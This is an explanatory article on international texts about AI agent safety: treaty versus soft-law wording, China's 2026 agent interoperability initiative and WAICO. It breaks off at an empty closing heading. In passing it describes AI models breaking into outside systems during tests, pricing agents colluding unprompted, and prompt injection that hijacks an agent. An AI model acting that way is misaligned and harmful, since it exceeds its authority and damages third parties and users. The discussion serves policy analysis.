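# Multilateral commitments on the safety and trustworthiness of AI agents

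## AI agents and the international bodies that address them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2025, governments, regional bodies and United Nations agencies have begun to publish texts on what should make agents safe and trustworthy. Some of these texts name agents, while others cover them through rules on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) or on AI as a whole. A multilateral commitment is an undertaking made in a public text by three or more states, or by states and companies together, so a proposal by one state does not count unless others join it.

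### From chatbot to agent

A traveller in Jakarta might ask an AI system for a four-night trip to Lisbon costing no more than 2,000 dollars. A chatbot would list flights and rooms, and the traveller would discard whatever looked wrong and make the bookings. An agent would make the bookings itself, so the traveller might not learn of a mistake until it appeared on a card statement.

The language model at the core of the agent first plans the work by breaking the request into smaller jobs, such as setting the dates, finding a flight and keeping a running total, and putting them in order. If the cheap flight has sold out, the model makes a new plan around other dates.

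A language model by itself only produces text. Developers therefore wrap it in software, called a scaffold, that turns some of the text into commands, such as searching an airline's site, reading the traveller's calendar or sending an email. The scaffold runs each command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the bookings are complete or the agent reaches a limit on steps or money. Much of this communication now follows shared formats. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes several of them, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how agents access tools and data.

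The agent may then pay with a card the traveller has stored with a travel app, or through a newer channel such as x402, a protocol for very small payments between agents. Coinbase, Google, Visa and other companies back x402. Its payments settle on a blockchain, and when a payment becomes final depends on the blockchain.

The guesthouse in Lisbon may have its own agent, which quotes prices and takes reservations. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, gives the two agents a common way to find each other and exchange messages. The ability of agents from different makers to work together through shared protocols is called interoperability.

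The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. Its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it for longer, with minimal supervision. In this example, one program that books the whole trip is an AI agent. A program that gives the flight to one agent and the room to another, then reconciles their results, is closer to agentic AI. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) derives this distinction from the features that existing definitions cite most often, so the distinction reflects how the terms are used and is not a legal test.

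Other public bodies define the terms differently. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with the way six leading developers build their agents, and found technical inaccuracies in every definition. Because the definitions differ, one international text may cover a booking system that another does not, even where both use the word "agent".

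### What the booking leaves unsettled

Suppose the agent reserves rooms at three guesthouses to keep its options open, then cancels two too late. The owners of those two lose a night's income, and the traveller finds 2,300 dollars in charges.

Delegation is the grant of authority by which a person or organisation lets an agent act for it, within stated limits. The traveller set a spending limit but gave no instruction about holding several rooms, so it is unclear whether the traveller authorised this. The owners in Lisbon could not see what limits the traveller had or had not set, and they may not have known that software was making the reservation, or whose software it was. Agent identity, a verifiable record of which agent is acting, who runs it and for whom it acts, would give them some of this information. But an agent with a verified identity could still carry out a stranger's orders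 through prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text on a web page that the model treats as an instruction.

Stopping the agent is difficult because, by the time the traveller closes the app, it may have sent emails, paid a deposit and triggered a response from the guesthouse's agent. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a less extreme case, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which the foundation announced in September 2026 after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for continuous monitoring and for automated containment that works at the speed of the AI systems. A person who approves each step cannot keep up with agents that exchange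 messages in fractions of a second.

The two owners could seek compensation from the traveller, the company that runs the travel app, the developer that trained the model, or the supplier of their own booking agent if it misread the cancellation. Each could plausibly blame another. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists liability rules, insurance and procurement standards as ways to give all of them a reason to take care. All three measures would need agent identity to trace an agent's actions to a responsible party. An insurer, for example, cannot price a risk that it cannot trace to a policyholder.

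Some problems arise only when agents interact. Two pricing agents could settle on a high room rate without anyone telling them to collude, and a hostile agent could persuade the traveller's agent to accept a worse deal. An evaluator who tests the booking agent alone will see neither problem, so the foundation asks for test environments with several agents.

Ruan offers some early evidence from OpenClaw, open software for running personal agents, and Moltbook, a social network for them. Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12% of which were active during the period studied, and the agents succeeded at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks. A breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens, the credentials that let software use an account, and attackers slipped 1,184 malicious add-ons into the supply chain for OpenClaw agents. Ruan reads these incidents as symptoms of missing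 institutions. That may be right, but ordinary software registries suffer similar attacks, and the incidents would support the argument better if they showed harm that only interacting agents can cause.

Borders make these problems worse. The traveller is in Indonesia, the model's developer may be in the United States, and the owners who lost money are in Portugal. A Portuguese court may accept the owners' claim but have no quick way to obtain the agent's logs from California. Ruan examined five governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and Singapore's framework for agents, and found provisions that assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed person for whom the agent acts. Neither assumption fits software that anyone can install anywhere. One security firm counted more than 135,000 publicly exposed OpenClaw installations across 82 countries. A state can regulate the companies and users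 within its reach, but it needs the cooperation of other states to deal with the rest.

### How far agents have spread and how long a task they can finish

Nobody has a full count of the AI agents in use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, notes that it is unclear even who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them. The index documents 30 widely used products in depth and leaves out smaller ones.

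Company surveys give a rougher but broader picture. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Software is the most visible use. About two in ten respondents reported scaling coding agents, and nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with such tools.

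IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives in 33 geographies between April and June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48% of them said that agents act across workflows, and 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. IBM sells AI products and the respondents were in charge of AI, so the first figure is probably higher than it would be for companies in general. Both surveys count organisations, so they leave out people who use agents privately, like the traveller in Jakarta.

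The usual measure of what agents can finish comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a supervisor has less time to step in than the number of hours suggests.

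By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's existing test. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and The Decoder reported that this was because only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to press reports cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The models did less well on work that calls for judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

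In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company reported that agents had finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) noted that the agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

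Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such numbers undercut the benchmark. Naam's extrapolation of METR's trend gives the leading models of September a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes OpenAI measured in its own work and 177 times Google's figure of roughly 9 minutes. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work is messier and harder to grade, as METR acknowledges. The in-house figures are the better guide to what a company can safely leave an agent to do today, while METR's series better shows how capability is changing over time. Drafters of international texts have to account for agents that often fail at ordinary work now but whose capability may double several times before a slow negotiation ends.

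### The texts and the bodies behind them

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, takes over a classic definition of multilateralism: three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles of conduct. Companies and civil society groups now sit in on much of the diplomacy about AI, but Natorski finds that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and how to carry it out. Most of the results are soft law, meaning texts that state expected conduct but create no duty enforceable in law. They come in several forms:

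- A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that ratify it. Ratification often takes years.
- Regional law comes from a body to which states have given power to legislate. The EU's AI Act applies in all member states and to many foreign companies that sell there.
- A leaders' declaration carries the names of presidents and prime ministers. It has political weight and seldom much detail.
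- A ministerial statement is the equivalent from ministers for one field, such as digital affairs, and tends to be more specific.
- An action plan lists projects for the coming years, sometimes with dates and responsible offices.
- A technical standard specifies how a product or protocol should work, for instance how one agent proves its identity to another. Companies may follow it voluntarily, or because a law or a customer requires it.
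- Joint guidance is practical advice that agencies from several countries sign together, often on security.

The bodies that produce these texts differ a good deal in membership and in purpose.

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| ASEAN | The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, eleven states that work by consensus |
| APEC | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States and China |
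| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | The United Nations agency for digital technologies, which develops technical standards |
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), with the EU taking part |
| OECD | An organisation of mostly high-income countries that gathers data and writes policy standards, including its AI Principles of 2019 |
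| Council of Europe | A human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, with its own treaty on AI |
| EU | A union of 27 states that can pass binding law |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024 |

The bodies' memberships only partly overlap. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN and APEC, Portugal to the EU and the Council of Europe, and the United States to APEC and the G7. Of the bodies in the table, only the ITU has all three countries in the travel example as members. Its standards could help the guesthouse owners find out whose agent made the reservations, but the owners would still have to claim the lost income in a national court.

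## How to tell a duty from a statement of intent

International texts on AI often put duties, promises and opinions side by side, in the same formal tone. A reader can separate them by putting six questions to each clause, in this order:

1. Who must act? A clause may name states, companies or an international body. If it names only "stakeholders", nobody in particular has to do anything.
2. How strong is the verb? "Recognise" requires nothing, while "shall" is the usual verb for a duty.
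3. What must they do? An outsider can see whether a company has reported an incident, but not whether it has "promoted trust".
4. To which systems? The clause may cover AI agents, frontier models or all AI, with or without a definition.
5. By when? Without a date, a government that has done nothing is never late.
6. Who checks? Somebody other than the one who must act has to be able to find out whether it happened.

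The answers show how much a clause requires. Whether that requirement is legally binding also depends on the type of document, so the same sentence can be law in a treaty and a political promise in a declaration.

### From "recognise" to "shall"

The invented examples below all concern agent identity.

| Verb | Invented example | What the states have promised |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | "We recognise the value of agent identity." | Nothing. They share an opinion. |
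| Encourage | "We encourage developers to adopt agent identity." | Nothing of their own. They would like others to act. |
| Call for | "We call for all developers to adopt agent identity." | Still nothing of their own, though the request is more pressing. |
| Commit to | "We commit to requiring agent identity by 2028." | To act themselves, as a political promise. |
| Shall | "Each party shall require agent identity by 2028." | To act themselves, as a legal duty if the text is a treaty. |

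The largest step is from "call for" to "commit to", because there the states stop addressing other people and take on the work themselves.

This ranking is a drafting custom, and it varies between governments. The US State Department, in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in texts that they do not want to be legally binding, and suggests "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. Malaysia uses "will" for non-binding commitments, according to a survey of state practice and case law by the International Law Commission (2025), the United Nations body of legal experts that helps codify international law. The State Department warns that, for the United States, "will" does not necessarily make a commitment non-binding, and recommends avoiding it. Both countries belong to APEC, so their lawyers could read the same sentence in an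 APEC text differently.

### Why "commit to" creates no legal duty

In 2018 the International Court of Justice ruled on Bolivia's claim that Chile had a duty to negotiate over Bolivian access to the Pacific. The court held that an agreement creates an obligation only if its terms, its subject and the conditions of the negotiations show that the states intended to bind themselves legally. Where the text does not settle the matter, the court looks at all the evidence. According to the International Law Commission's survey, even where states have made a commitment, its terms must still show an intention to be legally bound. Leaders who "commit to" something in a political declaration have stated publicly what they plan to do, but have not accepted that a court may hold them to it.

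The verb "undertake" does not always create a legal duty. In 2002 China and the ASEAN states signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. It had a preamble and signatures, called the states "Parties", and said that they "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully. The International Court of Justice had read the same verb in the Genocide Convention as accepting an obligation. The tribunal in the later arbitration between the Philippines and China nevertheless found that the declaration was not a binding agreement on settling disputes. Much of it reaffirmed duties that the states already had, and the word "agree" appeared only in a promise to work towards a future code. Documents from the negotiations and the states' later conduct also supported this finding.

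China also argued that a series of joint statements with the Philippines had reinforced one another until they became binding. The tribunal rejected this, and the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Bolivia. Repeating an AI safety pledge at every summit therefore gives it no legal force, though it may make breaking the pledge more embarrassing.

### What makes a text a treaty

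The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four conditions for a text to be a treaty. The text must be in writing, international law must govern it, the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. A company has no such power, so signing a joint pledge with governments does not make it a party to a treaty.

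A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main set of rules on the subject, an agreement can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation". The International Court of Justice has treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty, partly because it had a clause on its entry into force. The court reached the same conclusion about a declaration signed by the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria.

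A disclaimer stating that a text is not legally binding is better evidence. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the International Law Commission's drafting committee considers such a disclaimer "normally sufficient" to identify what the states intended. The committee chose "normally" because other provisions, such as a clause on settling legal disputes, may contradict the disclaimer. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a presumption that the text is not binding, but others opposed this. The committee left its detailed list of other indicators for a later session, so readers of a text without a disclaimer still have to weigh its wording, final clauses and negotiating history together.

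News reports use four verbs for what governments do with a finished text, often as if they were interchangeable:

- Adopting a treaty fixes its wording. It binds nobody yet. For a declaration, adoption is often the last step.
- Signing a treaty usually shows that a state is willing to continue. The state must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the rest. If the treaty needs no ratification, signature alone can bind. Signing a political declaration records support for it.
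- Ratifying is the act by which a state consents to be bound. The interval after signature gives a government time to obtain approval at home and pass the laws it needs. The treaty binds the state once it is in force, which for many treaties means after a set number of states have ratified. A state that joins later usually does so by accession, with the same legal effect.
- Endorsing is not a step in the Vienna Convention at all. A government that endorses a text supports it publicly, often without signing anything.

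Who signs also matters. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their state to a treaty by virtue of their office. A digital minister would normally need a document granting that authority, which is one more reason not to read a ministerial statement on AI as a treaty.

### Two invented clauses

Neither of these clauses comes from a real text.

Invented clause A: "We recognise the importance of trustworthy AI agents."

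Invented clause B: "Each provider listed in Annex 1 shall report every serious AI agent incident to the Agent Incident Office within 72 hours of discovering it."

| Question | Invented clause A | Invented clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody | The providers in Annex 1 |
| How strong is the verb? | "Recognise", the weakest | "Shall", the strongest |
| What must they do? | Nothing | Report serious incidents |
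| To which systems? | AI agents, without a definition | AI agents, without a definition |
| By when? | No date | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The Office receives reports but has no stated power to look for missing ones |

Clause A answers at most two of the six questions, and every clause answers at least one, since every clause has a verb. Clause B answers five fully and the sixth only in part, because an office that only receives reports will not hear about incidents that providers do not report. A right to inspect the providers' logs would close that gap.

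Clause B also does not define "serious". One provider might report the late cancellations in the Lisbon example as a serious incident, while another might treat them as a customer complaint, and both readings would be defensible under this wording.

In a leaders' declaration, clause B would be a detailed request to companies. In a treaty, it would bind the states party to it, and most of them would have to pass a national law before any provider had to report. The EU could impose it on companies directly through a regulation. Clause A would create no duty even in a treaty, because it specifies no act for anyone to perform.

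### Common misreadings

A qualifier can cancel the duty that a strong verb seems to create. If states "will, as appropriate, require agent identity", each state decides what is appropriate, and one that requires nothing can claim to have complied. "Where feasible" and "in line with national law" work in a similar way. Such phrases can be included in good faith, since legal systems differ and fewer states might agree to a text without them. For instance, the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers openly lets each jurisdiction implement it in its own way, as Natorski notes. But a reader should treat every qualifier as leaving part of the decision to whoever is supposed to act.

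Another mistake is to report a host's proposal as an agreement. Host governments do much of the drafting, so a draft may exist, and may reach journalists, well before anyone has accepted it. The Netherlands, for example, prepared and negotiated the collective text for the first summit on military AI before delegates reached The Hague. Attendance is also weak evidence of support, because a state can send a delegate to discuss a text without accepting any of it. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Natorski counts around 40 states in its workshops but found no official full list of participants. It is safer to call a text a proposal until a list of supporting states appears.

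Press summaries sometimes make a statement of intent sound like a duty. When the US State Department released a declaration on the military use of AI in 2023, Potomac Officers Club's *New State Department Guidance Covers International Military AI Use* described best practices that the United States and other nations "would agree to abide by". The same article noted that the declaration was not legally binding, but a reader who saw only the opening could easily have taken it for a binding agreement. Checking the verb in the original clause is a reliable way to avoid this mistake.

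The number of supporters can also change after a text is published. That same US declaration had 47 endorsements in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024. Two articles with different totals may both be right, so a count needs a date. It also should not combine states that endorsed a text with states that only attended the meeting.

### The case for and against soft law

Governments can adopt soft law quickly. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the United States argued that soft law's main benefit is flexibility, because governments can record a shared understanding or a political commitment with few procedures. The US president can enter into such a text without approval from Congress, although carrying it out may depend on laws that Congress passes. Treaties can take much longer. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.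 If an agreement on AI agents took as long, it would first apply to systems that its drafters had never seen.

Non-binding texts are also easier to revise. Changing a treaty takes the same formalities as making it, and often the consent of every party. ASEAN issued a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later.

The lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal made the best-known general scholarly case for soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They argued that it is easier to negotiate, takes less sovereignty from states, and suits problems that governments do not yet understand well. All of this fits AI agents. It is less certain that soft law attracts wide membership. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United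 Kingdom refused, although it would have created no legal duty for them. Natorski attributes their refusal to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The refusal at least suggests that governments see drawbacks to endorsing such wording.

The French jurist Prosper Weil took the opposing view in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). He objected to treating rules as binding by degrees, because this blurs the line between law and everything else and makes it harder for states to know what they owe one another. His objection leads to the practical complaints that a state faces no legal sanction for breaking a political promise, and that drafters who want everyone's support tend to choose wording that nobody could clearly violate.

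The complaint about vague wording is the stronger of the two. Treaties often have weak enforcement too. Malaysia, for example, told the United Nations that even in its binding agreements it often prefers negotiation to an international tribunal. And a declaration can still name who must act, by when, and who will check. A declaration that answered all six questions would probably do more for the safety of agents than a treaty full of "as appropriate", because outsiders could at least see who had failed to act.

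But some problems do need law. The United States defended non-binding texts but accepted that they do not suit cooperation that has to allocate rights or create obligations to pay. Compensating people whom an agent harms in another country is cooperation of that kind. A declaration urging governments to help the guesthouse owners in Lisbon would not give the owners a right to the money.

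## China's proposal for trusted and interoperable agents

On 17 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, proposed a Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. It did so at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which was also a high-level government meeting on AI governance. Beijing News' *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026) contains the full Chinese text, ten points of one or two sentences each. The CAC wants an open, trusted, safe and inclusive "ecosystem" of agents and wants to prevent an "intelligence divide".

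Dahe's *未来全球智能体如何建设良好生态？* (2026), which reproduces a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology as saying that trust comes from a unified identity mechanism, interconnection from common network protocols, and interoperability from shared standards for interfaces and meaning. In the Lisbon example, trust would let the guesthouse's agent check who is behind a request, interconnection would get the request to that agent, and interoperability would mean that both agents interpret "free cancellation" the same way.

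The initiative grew out of China's domestic work on agents. The government issued a policy on agents in May 2026. Two days before the initiative's launch in Shanghai, *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, explained a new series of national standards on connecting them. The May policy defines agents as systems with autonomous "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (Sinocism's translation), but the initiative does not define them.

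### Technology and standards

Point 1 of the proposal calls on all countries to invest more in the basic technologies that agents everywhere would need, including agent identifiers and ways for agents to recognise one another when they work together.

Before the guesthouse owners can rely on an agent's identifier, somebody has to link it to the company or person running the agent, the agent has to prove that the identifier is its own, and somebody has to be able to withdraw it after misuse. For identifiers to work across borders, a Portuguese system, for example, would also have to accept a credential from an Indonesian issuer without checking the operator again. The proposal does not list these problems, but research on agent identity would have to solve them.

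To carry out point 1, a government would have to spend more on this research than it does now, perhaps through university grants or a larger budget for its standards institute. The text specifies neither an amount nor a baseline for measuring the increase. It also does not require governments to publish the results or deploy an identity system, so one extra grant would satisfy it.

Another aim of the same point is to move groups of agents from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration". This probably means that agents should coordinate without a central program scripting each exchange. Agents that coordinate freely are harder to supervise, but none of the ten points mentions human oversight or a way to stop an agent.

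Point 2 concerns standards. The drafters support international standards for agent interoperability that are open, non-discriminatory and transparent, with broad participation by all countries. They want agents to be compatible at four levels:

- Interfaces determine how one program calls on another, such as where the traveller's agent sends a request for a room.
- Connection protocols, such as Google's A2A, carry messages between agents.
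- Semantics is shared meaning, for instance whether a quoted price includes tax.
- Processes are the order of steps, such as a hold, a deposit and a confirmation.

A shared process standard might have prevented the late cancellations in Lisbon if it had fixed how long an unpaid hold lasts.

To carry out this point, a state would send experts to the committees that write the standards, then change any national standards that conflicted with the result. The proposal also calls for "mutual recognition", which could mean accepting agents that a laboratory in another country has tested. Its open mechanism for checking and updating the standards would need test software and someone to run it. The proposal names no body to do any of this, though the ITU, which has a focus group on agents, is an obvious candidate. It also leaves "non-discriminatory" undefined. The term could mean that every company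 may use a standard on the same licence terms, or that no country's companies may be kept out of the drafting.

### Infrastructure and uses

The proposal encourages everyone to study how agents should connect and to build an open, shared infrastructure for an "intelligent internet" (point 3). It does not specify what this infrastructure would consist of or who would pay for it. The infrastructure would probably need a directory in which agents can look each other up. Whoever ran the directory could leave out particular agents and might learn much about who does business with whom.

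Point 4 lists uses for connected agents, from scientific research and industry to consumer spending, and gives priority to climate change, public health, fair access to education and poverty reduction. The list includes "social governance", a Chinese policy term that covers public order as well as local services. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, an English summary, lists the milder-sounding "public services". In point 5, China welcomes companies of all sizes, research institutes, open-source communities, and rich and poor countries into a global agent industry. Neither point would require a government to change anything.

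### Safety and ethics

Point 6, the main safety clause, calls for a safety framework that covers an agent's whole life cycle, with safety and ethics built into research, deployment, operation and maintenance. It also calls for attention to agents' effects on cybersecurity, and for responsible release and use. Under the proposal, connected agents should never cross a "safety bottom line" or a "red line" of human dignity.

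A state that took the proposal seriously could require developers to test an agent both alone and alongside other agents before release. At deployment, it would need rules on what the agent may spend or delete and who is responsible for any damage it causes. While the agent runs, the operator would have to keep logs and report incidents, and a regulator would need the power to order a shutdown. When the operator retires the agent, somebody should cancel its credentials so that a forgotten copy cannot keep making bookings. Most countries would need new legislation for at least some of these measures.

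The text specifies none of these measures. A government with a general AI ethics guide could claim that it already has a framework, and that would be hard to disprove. The red lines have the same weakness, because the drafters name no act that would cross them. The clause is also hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. One government could read the clause as a call to prevent accidents, and another as a call to protect its networks.

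Point 9 calls for norms for agents that work across cultures and languages, and for respect for each country's model of governance and choice of values. Like "in line with national law", this wording lets each state decide how much to accept. A state could, for instance, adopt a safety framework but leave out independent evaluation, meaning tests by a body that neither built the agent nor answers to its maker, by arguing that such tests do not suit its system. Point 9 also calls for avoiding "one-way output", which apparently means that one country should not export its rules to the rest. China could cite that phrase against American or European standards, but other governments could just as easily cite it against Chinese ones.

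### Data

When the traveller's agent books a room, passport details may pass from Indonesia to Portugal through a model provider in the United States. Point 7 calls on countries to respect one another's rules on data security and personal information, and advocates a framework for secure, compliant and orderly cross-border data transfers. Each country would keep its own rules, so the agent's operator would still have to satisfy all of them.

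The clause covers the data that agents exchange while they work, but does not mention access to records afterwards. A framework of this kind that included such access could have helped a Portuguese court obtain an agent's logs from California.

### Help for developing countries

Point 8 encourages support for developing countries, including infrastructure, open-source tools, training and funding, through cooperation among developing countries and between them and richer ones. Point 10 states that "we will work together" to improve AI literacy among children, older people, disabled people and people with few skills. This is the only first-person commitment in the proposal, and it has no budget or date.

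President Xi Jinping made a more specific pledge in his speech at the conference, promising developing countries 5,000 places for AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Outsiders could check in 2031 whether China had provided the places. The pledge politically binds only China, and it concerns AI in general rather than agents specifically.

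### What the initiative requires, and of whom

Put to the three most important points, the six questions give these answers.

| Question | Point 1: identity research | Point 2: open standards | Point 6: life-cycle safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | All countries | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| How strong is the verb? | "Call on" | "Support" | "Call for" |
| What must they do? | Spend more on research | Develop compatible standards | Set up a safety framework |
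| To which systems? | Agents, without a definition | Agents, without a definition | Agents, without a definition |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody checks the states; a proposed mechanism would check the standards | Nobody |

Point 1 is the clearest of the three because it specifies who should act, but it is also the least demanding. The safety clause, which does not specify who should act, would take the most work to carry out.

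The drafters write as "we" throughout, but it is unclear whom that includes. Xinhua's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026), the state news agency's launch report, attributes the initiative to the CAC "together with relevant parties" and names none of them. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative* (2026), an entry in a database of digital policies, lists China as the only implementer and the status on 17 July as "under deliberation". CADE describes the initiative as a proposal for cooperation rather than a binding agreement.

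No other government was on record as a participant at the launch, and it is unclear whether any has joined since. The text invites everyone who shares its vision to take part, but does not explain how a government would join or who would keep a list of participants. According to CCTV, the next step is to bring governments, companies, researchers and open-source groups together through the Shanghai conference. China also chairs APEC in 2026 and could seek support there. For now the initiative is a Chinese proposal and does not count as a multilateral commitment.

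### Two principles that are missing from the text

According to the CCTV report, the initiative sets out three principles that together lay a foundation for agents to cooperate safely across borders: trusted identity authentication, traceable behaviour and definable responsibility.

Neither "traceable behaviour" (行为可追溯) nor "definable responsibility" (责任可界定) appears in the Chinese text. The closest wording on responsibility is about "responsible innovation" and releasing agents "responsibly", which does not settle who is liable. The text contains nothing similar to traceability, such as a requirement to keep logs. Authentication has a little more support because point 1 asks for research on identifiers, but the text does not require any agent to prove its identity.

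The report also describes trusted interaction as a precondition for all cooperation between agents on different systems, but the initiative's text sets no such condition. In the same report, Zhang Yitian, who heads an AI governance institute at the Harbin Institute of Technology, says that the initiative's approach would keep the technology under human control. The CAC may intend this, but the ten points do not include it. Anyone relying on the commentary would wrongly believe that China has proposed rules on logs and liability.

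### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the launch, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement is a treaty that countries sign and ratify. It is separate from the initiative, so signing it did not mean accepting the ten points on agents.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China proposed the organisation at the previous year's conference, but no country formally announced membership until July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026). The first signatories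 included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, among them Indonesia.

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam then signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. None of the signatories named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the EU.

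China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement, and accepting it has the same legal effect as ratifying it. Russia's foreign ministry must now notify China, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Neither announcement gives the number of states that must ratify before the agreement enters into force. WAICO was not yet fully operating in November. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Cao and Sun (2026) quote a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who promised to move it towards full operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

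WAICO does not appear to have an explicit mandate over agents, and the ministry's description does not mention them. RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the founding members belong, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that AI systems are interoperable and supporting open-source software. Standards for agents would fit under the first two, so WAICO could take up point 2 of the initiative without any change to its functions, though no source reports that it plans to.

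WAICO's relation to the United Nations is disputed. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business outlet Caixin, called it part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". China points out that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Both descriptions can be true, because an organisation can follow those purposes without being part of the UN. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the leaders of the BRICS group had rejected duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN at its centre. Three BRICS members, Brazil, Russia and China, have now signed up to a new body. They could answer that the UN does too little training and standards work for developing countries.

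The chair of the Shanghai conference also issued a statement. Wallstreetcn's *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), a reprint of the initiative, lists it as a separate document that CCTV News had published about two and a half hours earlier. Chairs usually issue such statements in their own name to sum up a meeting, without asking delegations to sign. Such a statement has no members, needs no ratification, and cannot give WAICO or any other body authority over agents. It also does not show that the governments present supported the ten points.

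### Who should set the standards for agents

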